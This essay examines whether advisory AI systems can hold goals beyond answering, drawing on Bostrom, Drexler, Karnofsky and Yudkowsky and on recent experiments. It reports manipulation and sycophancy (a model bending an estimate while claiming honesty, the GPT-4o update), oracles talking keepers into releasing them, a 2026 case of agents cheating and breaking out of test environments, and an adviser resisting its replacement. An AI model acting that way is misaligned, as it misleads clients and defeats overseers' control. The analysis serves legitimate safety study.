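# Whether AI Systems Built to Give Advice Can Have Goals Beyond Answering

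## What an advisory AI system is and what would count as a goal of its own

An advisory AI system produces only answers, forecasts or recommendations that people may act on. Examples include a program that proposes a diagnosis to a doctor and one that estimates the chance of a recession for a bank. The system changes nothing directly, so the doctor still has to write the prescription. The client is the person who asks for the advice and bears its consequences. The owner is the organization that builds, runs or pays for the system.

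Whether an AI system built only to give advice has any goal besides advising well depends on what it could mean for such a system to have a goal. Human advisers often gain from bad advice, as a broker on commission does when a client trades too much. An AI adviser has no salary or career, so one might expect its only goal to be advising well.

An agent here means a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. A trading program that places orders to raise a portfolio's value is an agent that acts directly. An advisory system can also be an agent, because "advisory" describes what a system's outputs can do and leaves open why it produces one output rather than another. For example, a system confined to text could still choose its words to influence what readers do next.

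### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Writers on AI safety usually call a very capable advisory system an oracle. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished oracles from genies and sovereigns. Katja Grace summarises the division in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts autonomously in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. Pocket calculators are already narrow oracles. In Bostrom's account, an oracle could be a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent that can act only through its answers.

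In an earlier paper, *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) asked whether a superintelligent system would be safe as an oracle, able to affect the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives an argument for each conclusion. In favor of oracles, he argues that people with opposed politics would disagree about which values to build into an autonomous AI but could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays confined and answers accurately. He also warns that an oracle can influence people through text, and that a clever enough one could persuade its keepers to release it or give them a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. He adds the condition that the oracle would do such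 things "if it wanted to".

Some later writing settles that condition by definition. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an entry in the online forum's wiki, reports a taxonomy in which true AIs are goal-oriented agents, so a question-answering system without goals is not an AI. The taxonomy puts advisers, question-answerers and predictors of future data in this non-AI group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that answering questions already requires a goal. Neither position helps a client find out whether a particular adviser has a goal beyond answering, which requires looking at how developers make these systems and how the systems behave.

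### How developers make an adviser

Most current AI advisers that people can consult in ordinary language are language models. Developers start by training a neural network to predict text. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training reduces the average of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability.

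The trained model writes an answer one token at a time, repeating the same process for each token. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes how the model converts the text so far into an internal state, uses that state to score each possible next token, selects one, and adds it to the text. The model may select the token with the highest score or draw one at random in proportion to the tokens' probabilities.

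A pure text predictor may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as good answers to medical questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Each stage has a training objective, which is the quantity that training adjusts the system to increase or reduce. The earlier stages reduce prediction error, and the last stage increases the score. The objective belongs to the training procedure, and the finished system does not have to contain any representation of it. A learned goal is what the trained system steers towards, if it steers towards anything. Suppose raters gave high scores to answers that were both correct and confident. The model may have learned to be correct,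 to sound confident, or only to use certain phrasings, and one cannot tell which from the scores alone. Armstrong made the same point about oracles, arguing that it is easier to teach a system safe behaviour through reinforcement learning than to write the aim down as a formula, but harder to check what the system has learned.

There is some evidence that what an AI system prefers can differ from what it was trained to do. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models showed stable preferences, for instance for explaining concepts over giving relationship advice, and training objectives do not explain many of these preferences. Preferring one kind of task is still far from trying to influence clients.

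A purpose-built adviser is one that developers designed and trained for a single advisory task. Most of today's advisers are instead general language models that an owner has given a role, often in a few paragraphs of instructions, and the same model may be writing software for someone else. Shkolnikov observes that assigning an objective to a character in a prompt does not make that objective the model's own. Likewise, instructing the character only to advise does not remove any leanings the model acquired in general training. An argument that relies on a system having been built only to advise therefore does not apply to these models as it stands.

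### One drug, three explanations

Suppose an AI medical adviser recommends drug A, a blood-pressure drug, more often than the evidence warrants. A doctor who compares its recommendations with the guidelines can find the excess but cannot tell from the comparison which of the following is causing it.

The system may be biased without having a goal. Its training text contained many favourable reports on drug A and few on the competitors, so the system rates drug A highly whenever high blood pressure comes up. The recommendation's effects play no part in producing it.

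A system that gives bad advice may be serving its owner's interest. For example, the owner may have a contract with the manufacturer of drug A and have written into the system's instructions that drug A should come first. The owner then gains from the bad advice, but the system is only following its instructions.

An advisory system may also have a self-directed goal, meaning an outcome it steers towards that neither the question nor its instructions call for. For example, if patients on drug A tended to come back with more questions during training, and returning patients raised the system's scores, the system might come to favour whatever brings patients back. Both the owner and the client might be unaware of this.

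The difference affects which remedies work. Better data on drug A would correct the bias, and a rule against paid placement would deal with the contract. Neither would do much about the learned goal, because a system that steers towards return visits would recommend drug B instead as soon as drug B produced more of them.

### A test that changes only the effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agency by that last feature, switching means when the effects change. On this definition, an agent is a system that would behave differently if it knew its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets prices for profit would set them differently if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

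Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right on icy ground, and it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If an experimenter swaps the two cheese probabilities and the mouse learns of it, these figures reverse, and a mouse that is after cheese will start going left. If the experimenter instead stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese, the mouse no longer adapts to how slippery the ice is, which shows that position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

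Kenton and colleagues also analyse a component that forecasts rewards and is trained to match its forecasts to the actual rewards. Its forecasts change when the world changes, so it qualifies as an agent whose aim is accuracy. By that standard a good adviser already has a goal, though an unobjectionable one. Finding a goal beyond answering requires a narrower test, which is whether the output would change if the effects of an answer changed but the question and the correct answer stayed the same. If P(*a* | *x*, *e*) is the probability that the system gives answer *a* to question *x* when answering has effects *e*, then a system that only answers has P(*a* | *x*, *e*) = P(*a* | *x*, *e*′) for any two sets of effects *e* and *e*′ that leave the correct answer unchanged.

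The tester could present the same patient to the medical adviser twice, once as someone who can return with questions and once as someone who never will. A system trained on lopsided text recommends drug A equally often in both cases, as does a system instructed to put drug A first. The system that steers towards return visits no longer has a reason to favour drug A in the second case.

A change in the output shows steering, but not where the aim came from. If the owner had instructed the system to maximise sales of drug A, the output would respond to anything that affected sales. Shkolnikov compares such a case to a person reading out a misleading script, where the listener is deceived but the strategy came from the script. To rule this out, a tester can delete the instruction and run the test again. If the owner put the preference in through training, there is no instruction to delete,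 and only the training records could show where it came from.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this form in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to estimate quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, as accurately as possible. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, and the researchers then swapped the sides. Most models shifted their estimates to some degree towards the side that helped the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots and lowered it to 36 million by recalculating, just below the threshold of 40 million, while repeating that the estimate was honest.

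The number of spots does not depend on a donation, so this is steering by effects, but its source is less clear. One Qwen model's reasoning treated the good cause as something the user wanted, which would make the shift a misreading of the request rather than an aim of the model's own. Another task is harder to explain this way. When the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop than when the company was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias. But the company's name changed along with the effects, and the name alone might prompt more favourable text. Betley and colleagues describe many of the biases as small and do not assume that a model pursues the same values in other settings.

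Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, got a different result when they tested a different kind of output. They first had seven models rank outcomes, such as lives saved in various countries. They then gave the models writing tasks in which a sponsor would fund a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if the piece won a competition. Blind judges preferred the piece written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, although pieces written after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons. Attaching a harmful outcome did lower quality, and those pieces won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces that had no sponsor. A preference that a model shows when choosing between outcomes may therefore not affect its work, and a null result covers only the effects and outputs tested.

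A null result can also mislead if the system does not know that the effects have changed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) includes this knowledge as a condition in its restatement of the definition. The simplest way to tell a language model about the change is to put it in the prompt, but this changes the wording as well. Failure at a task may reflect a lack of ability rather than indifference, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures a model's willingness to use the capabilities it has. If an adviser cannot work out which drug brings patients back, the test cannot show whether it has learned to favour that drug.

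The tester must also decide what to count as the system. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy is generally not an agent, because it is frozen and will not adapt, but that the policy together with its training process is one. If an owner retrained the medical adviser every month on sales figures, each version might ignore a change in which drug was most profitable, but successive versions would still shift toward the most profitable drug. The choice of variables also matters, because a tester who records prescriptions but not return visits could conclude that the system values prescriptions for their own sake.

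### The intentional stance

An older and simpler approach is to ask whether it helps to treat the system as though it had goals. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called this the intentional stance. We assume that the system is a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it should have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. The stance works on people, most animals and chess computers. For example, it predicts that a chess computer will not take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Dennett held that anything is really a believer if the stance reliably predicts much of its behaviour. Adopting the stance is a choice, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. We could also predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it wants to, but this tells us nothing we did not already know.

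The stance is easy to apply and needs no access to the system's workings, which makes it useful for anticipating what an adviser will do. But it is poor at distinguishing the three medical advisers, because "It wants to sell drug A" predicts all of them about equally well until the circumstances change. Dennett accepted that two rival interpretations might fit equally well, but thought this mattered little in practice with human beings. It may matter a good deal with language models because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains, we can guess an animal's drives and infer its beliefs from what it does, whereas both are uncertain for a language model.

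The two approaches also disagree about simple devices. Dennett treats a thermostat as an intentional system of the most minimal kind. Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but they do count the thermostat and its designers together as one. The two approaches agree more about complicated systems, because Dennett expects a richly equipped system to respond appropriately when its surroundings change.

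Neither approach establishes that an AI system wants anything in the sense that a person does. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems as at least good evidence that they are intentional agents. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, replies that the apparent intentionality of language models is derived from elsewhere and that reasons do not guide their outputs. A client does not have to settle this dispute, because on either view a patient may get the wrong drug if the recommendation changes when only its effects on return visits change.

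## The argument that answering questions gives a system no reason to want anything else

Some writers think that a system built only to answer questions has no use for goals such as survival, resources or influence over its clients, because none of these would help it answer. If they are right, one could predict how a purpose-built adviser will behave without testing it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest version of this argument. Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that very capable AI could consist of many services that each perform a limited task, with no single agent pursuing goals in the world.

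### Four premises and a translation program

The argument runs through several parts of Drexler's report and comes down to four premises.

1. Instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it reach another goal, are useful only if its aims concern the future.
2. A bounded task, such as answering one question, ends when the system delivers its answer.
3. Planning beyond the task costs time and computing power, so optimising a system for its task removes such planning.
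4. High intelligence can serve a narrow aim, so a system can become more capable without its aims becoming broader.

If all four hold, a brilliant adviser has no more reason to protect itself than a pocket calculator has.

Drexler's main example is machine translation. A translation program takes in text in one language and returns it in another. Google's program had no goal beyond translating the sentence it received, and a far more intelligent program could do the same work without its task becoming any broader.

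Translating well nevertheless takes wide knowledge, which Drexler says includes human motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects. Google trained its program on tens of millions of sentence pairs. One version handled 12 language pairs with no more parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) than a version for a single pair. Researchers found that sentences with the same meaning produced similar internal states in the program, whatever language they were in. Drexler takes this as a sign that the program represented meaning largely independently of any particular language.

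The translation example shows that a system can know a great deal about the world and still use that knowledge for only one task. This matters because advisers need broad knowledge. A medical adviser that knew nothing about how patients behave, for example, would give poor advice. If narrow aims required ignorance, clients would have to choose between a safe adviser and a good one. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation in this respect.

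### Which goals make survival and resources useful

Drexler was responding to a line of thought that began with Omohundro's (2008) example of a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained that a robot can't play chess while it is turned off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

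In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some intermediate goals improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom discusses five intermediate goals, and his reasons for each also show when it would be of little use.

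| Intermediate goal | Why it helps | When it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | The agent can keep working towards its final goal | The final goal does not extend into the future |
| Keeping its final goals | The agent will go on pursuing them later | The final goal does not extend into the future, or changing it wins the trust of others |
| Becoming more intelligent | The agent makes better decisions | Reliable expert advice is available, or the improvement costs too much |
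| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Developing the technology costs more than it returns |
| More resources | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any goal | The agent cannot obtain or use them cheaply |

The thesis therefore covers many goals but not all. Drexler relies on the condition about the future, and the chess robot shows why it matters. The goal "play good chess" covers every game the robot might ever play, so shutdown would interfere with the goal by preventing any further games. If the robot's goal were only to find the best move in the current position, being off tomorrow would not affect that goal.

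Even a system that aims only to finish its current answer has a reason to keep running until it does. A translation program has this reason for about a second, and could do little in that time to prevent a shutdown. A system that spends three days on a research question has the same reason for three days, and may have more ways to act on it.

Some advisers also have tasks that continue past one answer, such as helping a patient manage high blood pressure over a year. Drexler himself mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to make conversations as long as possible. Each reply is short, but the objective covers the whole conversation. His premise fits an adviser that treats each question separately and remembers nothing between questions, but it fits less well when an owner wants a lasting relationship with the client.

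### Narrow aims with enormous subgoals

A goal can also be narrow in subject but have no limit on how well a system could achieve it. Drexler reports an example that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave in conversation around 1990. A machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess could adopt the subgoal of converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The goal concerns only one game, but "best possible" means more computing power could always help.

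An adviser that aims to be as certain as possible of its answer has a use for extra resources even after it has found the answer. Bostrom illustrates this with an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that all of them met the specifications. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking had no downside and the agent had nothing better to do, it would never stop.

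Whether an adviser ever stops checking its answer can depend on whether checking carries a penalty. Suppose that its first answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and that each check halves the remaining chance. The *n*th check then lowers the chance of error by 0.1/2ⁿ. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each check carries a penalty of 0.001, the adviser stops after six checks, because the sixth gains about 0.0016 and the seventh would gain only about 0.0008. If there is no penalty, every further check is worth making, and so is acquiring the computers to run it.

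Drexler's argument can accommodate this, because he does not rely on a narrow subject alone. He requires objectives with limits in space, time and scope, and wants them to penalize resource use and effects outside the task. "Give the best answer you can find in ten seconds on this computer" meets the requirement much better than "give the best possible answer". But the limits must be part of what the system aims at. If the owner pays for the computing power and the system's goal gives that cost no weight, the system is in the same position as the adviser whose checks are free.

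Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) rejects the chess example altogether. A chess program searches among moves on a board, and its goal has no meaning outside that search space, so on this view the program could not consider seizing computers. This describes an ordinary chess program well, because all its possible outputs are chess moves. It is less helpful for an adviser that works in ordinary language, which can describe computers, owners and shutdowns as easily as drugs and can recommend that someone buy more computers. Drexler's translation example is more useful here because it does not depend on the system being unable to represent the wider world.

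### Whether optimisation removes other planning

Drexler thinks that the more strongly developers optimise a system for a bounded task, the less likely it is to find some harmful plan. Designing a vehicle well for one purpose rules out others, so a racing car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Similarly, an efficient translation program will not plan a route for a car. Abilities that do not help with the task take up memory and computing time, so developers who care about cost will end up with systems that lack them. Drexler adds that developers can set these costs higher than the real price of computing to shape what the system learns.

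A penalty on computing works best when it is easy to tell which abilities the task requires. A translator, for example, has no use for route planning. It is harder to tell with the medical adviser that might learn to favour whichever drug brings patients back with more questions. To give good advice, it has to predict whether a patient will keep taking a drug that causes headaches. Predicting whether the patient will come back takes much the same knowledge, so removing that ability alone would save little computing. The penalty would discourage long and elaborate plans more than it would discourage a slight lean towards one drug.

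Alexander (2019) raises related doubts in a *Book Review* of the report. Some advice concerns situations with few past examples, such as defence against a nuclear attack, and seems to require general reasoning about the world. Drexler accepts this but thinks such reasoning can still be a service. Alexander also wonders whether developers might find it easier to train agents than services, for instance by letting systems learn in simulated worlds, and whether thinking well requires a system to choose what to look at and read next. If it does, some goal-directed behaviour is part of the task, and optimising for the task would strengthen that behaviour.

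The remaining premise, that high intelligence can serve a narrow aim, comes from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no limit on which final goal it could have. Drexler uses it to show that a superintelligent system could have a bounded goal. But the thesis equally allows unbounded goals, and Bostrom notes that it does not imply developers could easily give a system the goal they chose. The thesis therefore answers the objection that a highly intelligent system must have ambitious goals, but it does not show that modest goals are likely.

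### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on "tool AI"

A dispute in 2012 was about whether finding good answers requires something like an agent. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised an organization that worked on the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can ignore that route or change the settings. Nothing in the program gives it a reason to trick the user into taking a particular route.

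Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool using two short sets of instructions. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. If more data would improve the answer, the tool can recommend collecting it and explain why. Karnofsky concluded that it was a category error to describe such a program as wanting anything. He also objected that Omohundro had assumed his own conclusion by defining an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

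Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that the calculation was much harder than this description suggested. No program can score every possible plan, so a planning system has to search, and the plan it finds depends on how it searches as well as how it scores. His example was the Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians needed about 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves to solve, and another 15 to produce a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. To beat human experts at problems like this, a planning system would have to do original research and write its own programs.

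Yudkowsky also thought that displaying the answer could be dangerous. A plan for curing a disease may be too complicated for its readers to check, so the system has to choose what to tell them. If it chooses explanations for their effect on the reader, it is already an agent. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the patient commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

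The two parts of the reply affect Drexler's argument differently. Powerful search does not by itself give a system an aim that outlasts the answer, since a program that examines a billion routes still only returns a route. But difficult questions make research, programming and perhaps more computing power part of the task, so optimisation would no longer remove them as waste. The example of the patient shows that a bad criterion for choosing answers can do harm even when the system has no aim beyond the conversation. Karnofsky's distinction holds for a system that scores plans by what would happen if someone followed them and then reports the scores faithfully. Whether a trained system does this depends on what it has learned, which cannot be inferred from the lack of an instruction to act.

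### Drexler's answer, and how it fits language models

Drexler considers a system that designs complicated machinery. It has to discuss with people what they want, model the physical world and produce plans, the same abilities that make a powerful oracle seem dangerous. He proposes dividing the work among several parts. One would turn the conversation into a rough description, another would turn that description into technical specifications, and a third would generate designs, simulate them and score the results. No part would have the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world, and people would decide what to build. Drexler also argues that developers need not reward a system for having its advice accepted, and that several different advisers could check one another.

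Dividing the work this way gives people more places to inspect it and leaves each part with a smaller task. Drexler accepts that some combinations of parts could still behave unexpectedly, and expects developers to learn to avoid them. He also expects something like self-preservation to appear across the industry, because owners keep the systems that provide useful services and scrap the others. This selection would favour systems that are hard to do without, even if no system had survival as a goal.

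Looking back in 2023, Drexler still thought that the report described AI development well. He had imagined specialised systems, however, and the same language model could now translate, answer medical questions and write code. He saw this partly as support for his view, because it showed that general abilities can serve limited roles. He also thought that models could be intelligent without having goals, but he worried that a model can play the part of an AI system that does have them, and may propose a plan for world conquest if prompted. He considered the usual ways of keeping models to a task, such as fine-tuning and prompting, to be flawed, though he thought they did keep the models' behaviour within bounds.

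For present-day advisers, this weakens the premise about optimisation more than the others. When a medical adviser runs on a general model, its owner has not removed the model's ability to plan, and would not want to if customers elsewhere use the same model to manage projects. Limits on time and memory still apply to each conversation, but the model was trained to plan, among other things.

A 2026 incident suggests that a bounded task may not be enough to limit a system's behaviour. During tests at OpenAI on the ExploitGym benchmark, more than 1,200 AI agents received tasks that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. The agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds of them broke out of their test environments and attacked outside infrastructure. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers from the evaluator METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research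 who investigated, said that the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, without a specific account of how it would help them cheat.

These agents could run programs and worked for days, which an adviser confined to text cannot do. The incident also does not show that they had aims beyond their tasks, because wider access might have helped them with those tasks. In that respect it resembles Minsky's chess machine, in which a limited task leads to a much larger subgoal because the system has no aim that takes the downsides into account.

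### The premise that carries the argument

Drexler's four premises describe tasks and what would be useful to a system that aims to complete them. Drawing a conclusion about an actual adviser requires a further premise, that its learned goal is as bounded as its task.

Suppose developers train two medical advisers on the same questions and score each answer separately. One learns to answer the current question correctly, while the other learns to bring about as many correct answers as possible over time. As long as an answer doesn't affect which questions come later, the two give the same answers and earn the same scores. They could differ once in use. If the owner asks whether to replace the system with a slightly better one, the first adviser has no reason to say anything but yes. The second might also say yes, since its replacement would give more correct answers. But if it learned to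 maximize the correct answers that it gives itself, it has a reason to find fault with the replacement. Drexler's argument therefore fits only the first adviser, even though both were trained on the same bounded task.

Drexler's reasons do make the bounded goal more likely in some cases. When developers train a small system from scratch on separate questions, nothing that happens after an answer can raise the system's score, and any machinery for pursuing longer-range aims is a burden with no benefit. A translation program of the kind Drexler described fits this case closely, but a general language model used as an adviser fits it much less well.

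## What happens when advice is rewarded for results, for acceptance or for quality

Training adjusts an advisory system towards whatever its owner scores highly, so the choice of score affects what the system is likely to learn. The owner of a medical adviser could score each recommendation by the patient's outcome, by whether the patient followed it, or by a judge's rating of its quality. In a short section of his report, Drexler concludes that some scores reward an adviser for manipulating its clients, and that a small change to the score can remove that reward.

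### Scoring an adviser by results

Advice produces results only if somebody acts on it, so training that rewards an adviser for results also rewards it for getting its advice accepted. Drexler expects such an adviser to at least distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks so that fallible clients choose the option it rates highest.

He makes the argument in words, but a formula helps to show where the incentive comes from. Suppose that following the advice leads to an outcome worth *V* on average, that ignoring it leads to one worth *W*, and that the client follows it with probability *p*. The adviser's expected score is

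*pV* + (1 − *p*)*W* = *W* + *p*(*V* − *W*).

Whenever *V* exceeds *W*, the score rises with *p*, so the adviser can score higher by wording the same advice more persuasively. Suppose *V* is 70 and *W* is 60. If honest wording persuades 50% of patients, the adviser scores 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 60 = 65. If exaggerating the benefits persuades 90%, it scores 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 60 = 69.

If the score includes everything patients care about, exaggeration helps them on average because more of them take the better drug, so an owner might see nothing wrong with it. But suppose the score counts only blood pressure, and the drug also causes headaches that reduce its real value to patients from 70 to 50. Switching from honest wording to exaggeration then lowers the patients' average from 55 to 51, but still raises the adviser's score from 65 to 69. Some of the patients persuaded by the exaggeration would otherwise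 have refused the drug because of the headaches.

Rewarding an AI adviser for persuasion makes it more likely to develop a goal of persuading patients. It might learn to predict how each patient will react and choose the wording most likely to persuade them. But training could also produce a simpler habit of describing benefits warmly, because warm descriptions scored well. This habit would be a bias without a goal, and it would persist even with patients whom warm descriptions put off.

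### Scoring only the advice that clients follow

Drexler's remedy is to optimise advice for its expected results given that the client accepts it. The expected value given acceptance does not depend on *p*, the probability of acceptance, so the score is *V*, which is 70 for both the honest and the exaggerated wording.

The owner has to leave refused advice out of the average score, because counting it as zero would reward persuasion more than before. Adding up the scores for accepted advice, instead of averaging them, would have the same effect.

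| How the owner scores the adviser | Honest wording | Exaggerated wording |
|---|---|---|
| Average result over all patients | 65 | 69 |
| Average result, with refusals counted as zero | 35 | 63 |
| Average result among patients who follow the advice | 70 | 70 |
| Share of patients who follow the advice | 50% | 90% |

Drexler also suggests that an adviser could offer several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, since people often cannot reduce what they want to a single number. A judge could then check that no option is worse than another in some respect and better in none. An adviser with nothing to gain from the client's choice could make mistakes only through lack of ability. Such an adviser could also propose a plan that satisfies the letter of a request but does harm. To prevent that, Drexler relies on the quality of the options and of their assessment.

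This remedy has a gap when an adviser has many clients. The argument works for a single patient whose prospects under the treatment are fixed. In practice, an owner observes the average outcome among patients who accepted, and the wording can change which patients accept.

Suppose an adviser recommends a treatment to 100 patients. It succeeds in 80% of the 50 easy cases and 40% of the 50 hard ones, so if everyone accepts, the success rate is 60%. If the adviser words its advice in a way that discourages the hard cases from accepting, only the easy ones remain and measured success rises to 80%, though no patient has received better advice. If the hard cases would succeed only 20% of the time without the treatment, the number of patients who do well falls from 60 to 50.

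Let *V*ₖ be the success rate for patients of type *k*, and let *m* be the wording. The measured result is the sum over all types of P(*k* | accepts, *m*) × *V*ₖ. The overall chance of acceptance no longer affects this result, but the wording still affects the mix of patients who accept. The remedy therefore works only if the wording does not change that mix in a way related to outcomes.

An owner could try to meet this condition by comparing patients whose cases are equally difficult, but this corrects only for difficulty that appears in the records. The owner could also ask some patients to agree to follow the recommendation before they read it, though this is harder to arrange for surgery than for restaurant recommendations. A third option is to estimate what would have happened to the patients who refused. Without a correction of this kind, training would reinforce a discouraging tone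 towards hard cases, even if the adviser had picked it up by accident.

### Scoring quality, before or after the outcome

An owner can avoid both problems by scoring the advice itself. For example, a doctor who has the patient's records could grade each recommendation without knowing whether the patient followed it. But judges who can recognise good advice are expensive and hard to find for the questions on which people most need help. (The owner could also check an adviser's projections against what later happens, though a forecast can influence events.) The cheapest judge is usually the client, who can give a rating as soon as the conversation ends.

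In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared immediate ratings with ratings given after the outcome. In their main experiment, a chatbot advised shoppers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see all the products' features, while the shoppers had to ask about them. The researchers trained small language models on 10,000 comparisons in which a larger language model played the customer. In one version the customer rated the conversation immediately, and in the other it first learned from a simulation how the purchase had turned out.

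When models were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' results got worse. One model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution, when none did. A model trained on the later ratings truthfully said that none did.

In a study with 200 people, participants rated the two kinds of adviser almost equally right after the conversation, giving 3.74 out of 5 to the one trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 to the other. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirements, the first adviser's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The researchers also scored each decision, giving −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price. The average score was −0.16 with the adviser trained on immediate ratings and 0.43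 with the other. The rates of regret were 64% and 23%, respectively.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference in terms close to Drexler's. An immediate rating depends on what the client expects to happen, which the adviser can influence by sounding optimistic. A simulated outcome can come from a model with no access to the conversation, so raising the client's expectations gains the adviser nothing. But feedback still depends on who accepts the advice. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If the adviser wrongly discouraged a customer from buying a suitable product, the customer would never find out and would have no reason to lower the rating.

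It is unclear whether the misleading models had learned a goal or a habit. Liang and colleagues also ran them on general tests unrelated to shopping. The model trained on immediate ratings did slightly worse than the original on a test of sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests (0.700 against 0.685, where lower is better). A tendency that carries over to a test with nobody to please looks more like a habit, but the difference is so small that it is weak evidence.

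### Competing for acceptance

Drexler did not expect competition to favour his remedy. If developers measure success by demand for their systems' answers, the most popular systems may be the most seductive, much as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. An owner that sells advertising also earns more from every extra visit.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this kind of competition. Two small language models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers fine-tuned the models on the version that the majority preferred. Harmful content, such as false claims about a product, increased in nine of ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. Real people also chose one trained model's product descriptions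 over those it had written before training 56.2% of the time.

Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For instance, the share of the Qwen model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Its success with customers barely changed in the same comparison, at 0.08 percentage points above an even split. If the model had learned to mislead customers to win them over, we would expect more misleading pitches to bring more sales. The Llama model's social media posts contained less disinformation after training, even though more of the simulated readers preferred them. These results are consistent with the models copying whatever features the winning texts happened to have.

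In a much larger case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's first statement about the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admits that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

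OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Its other automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reaction. Approval therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

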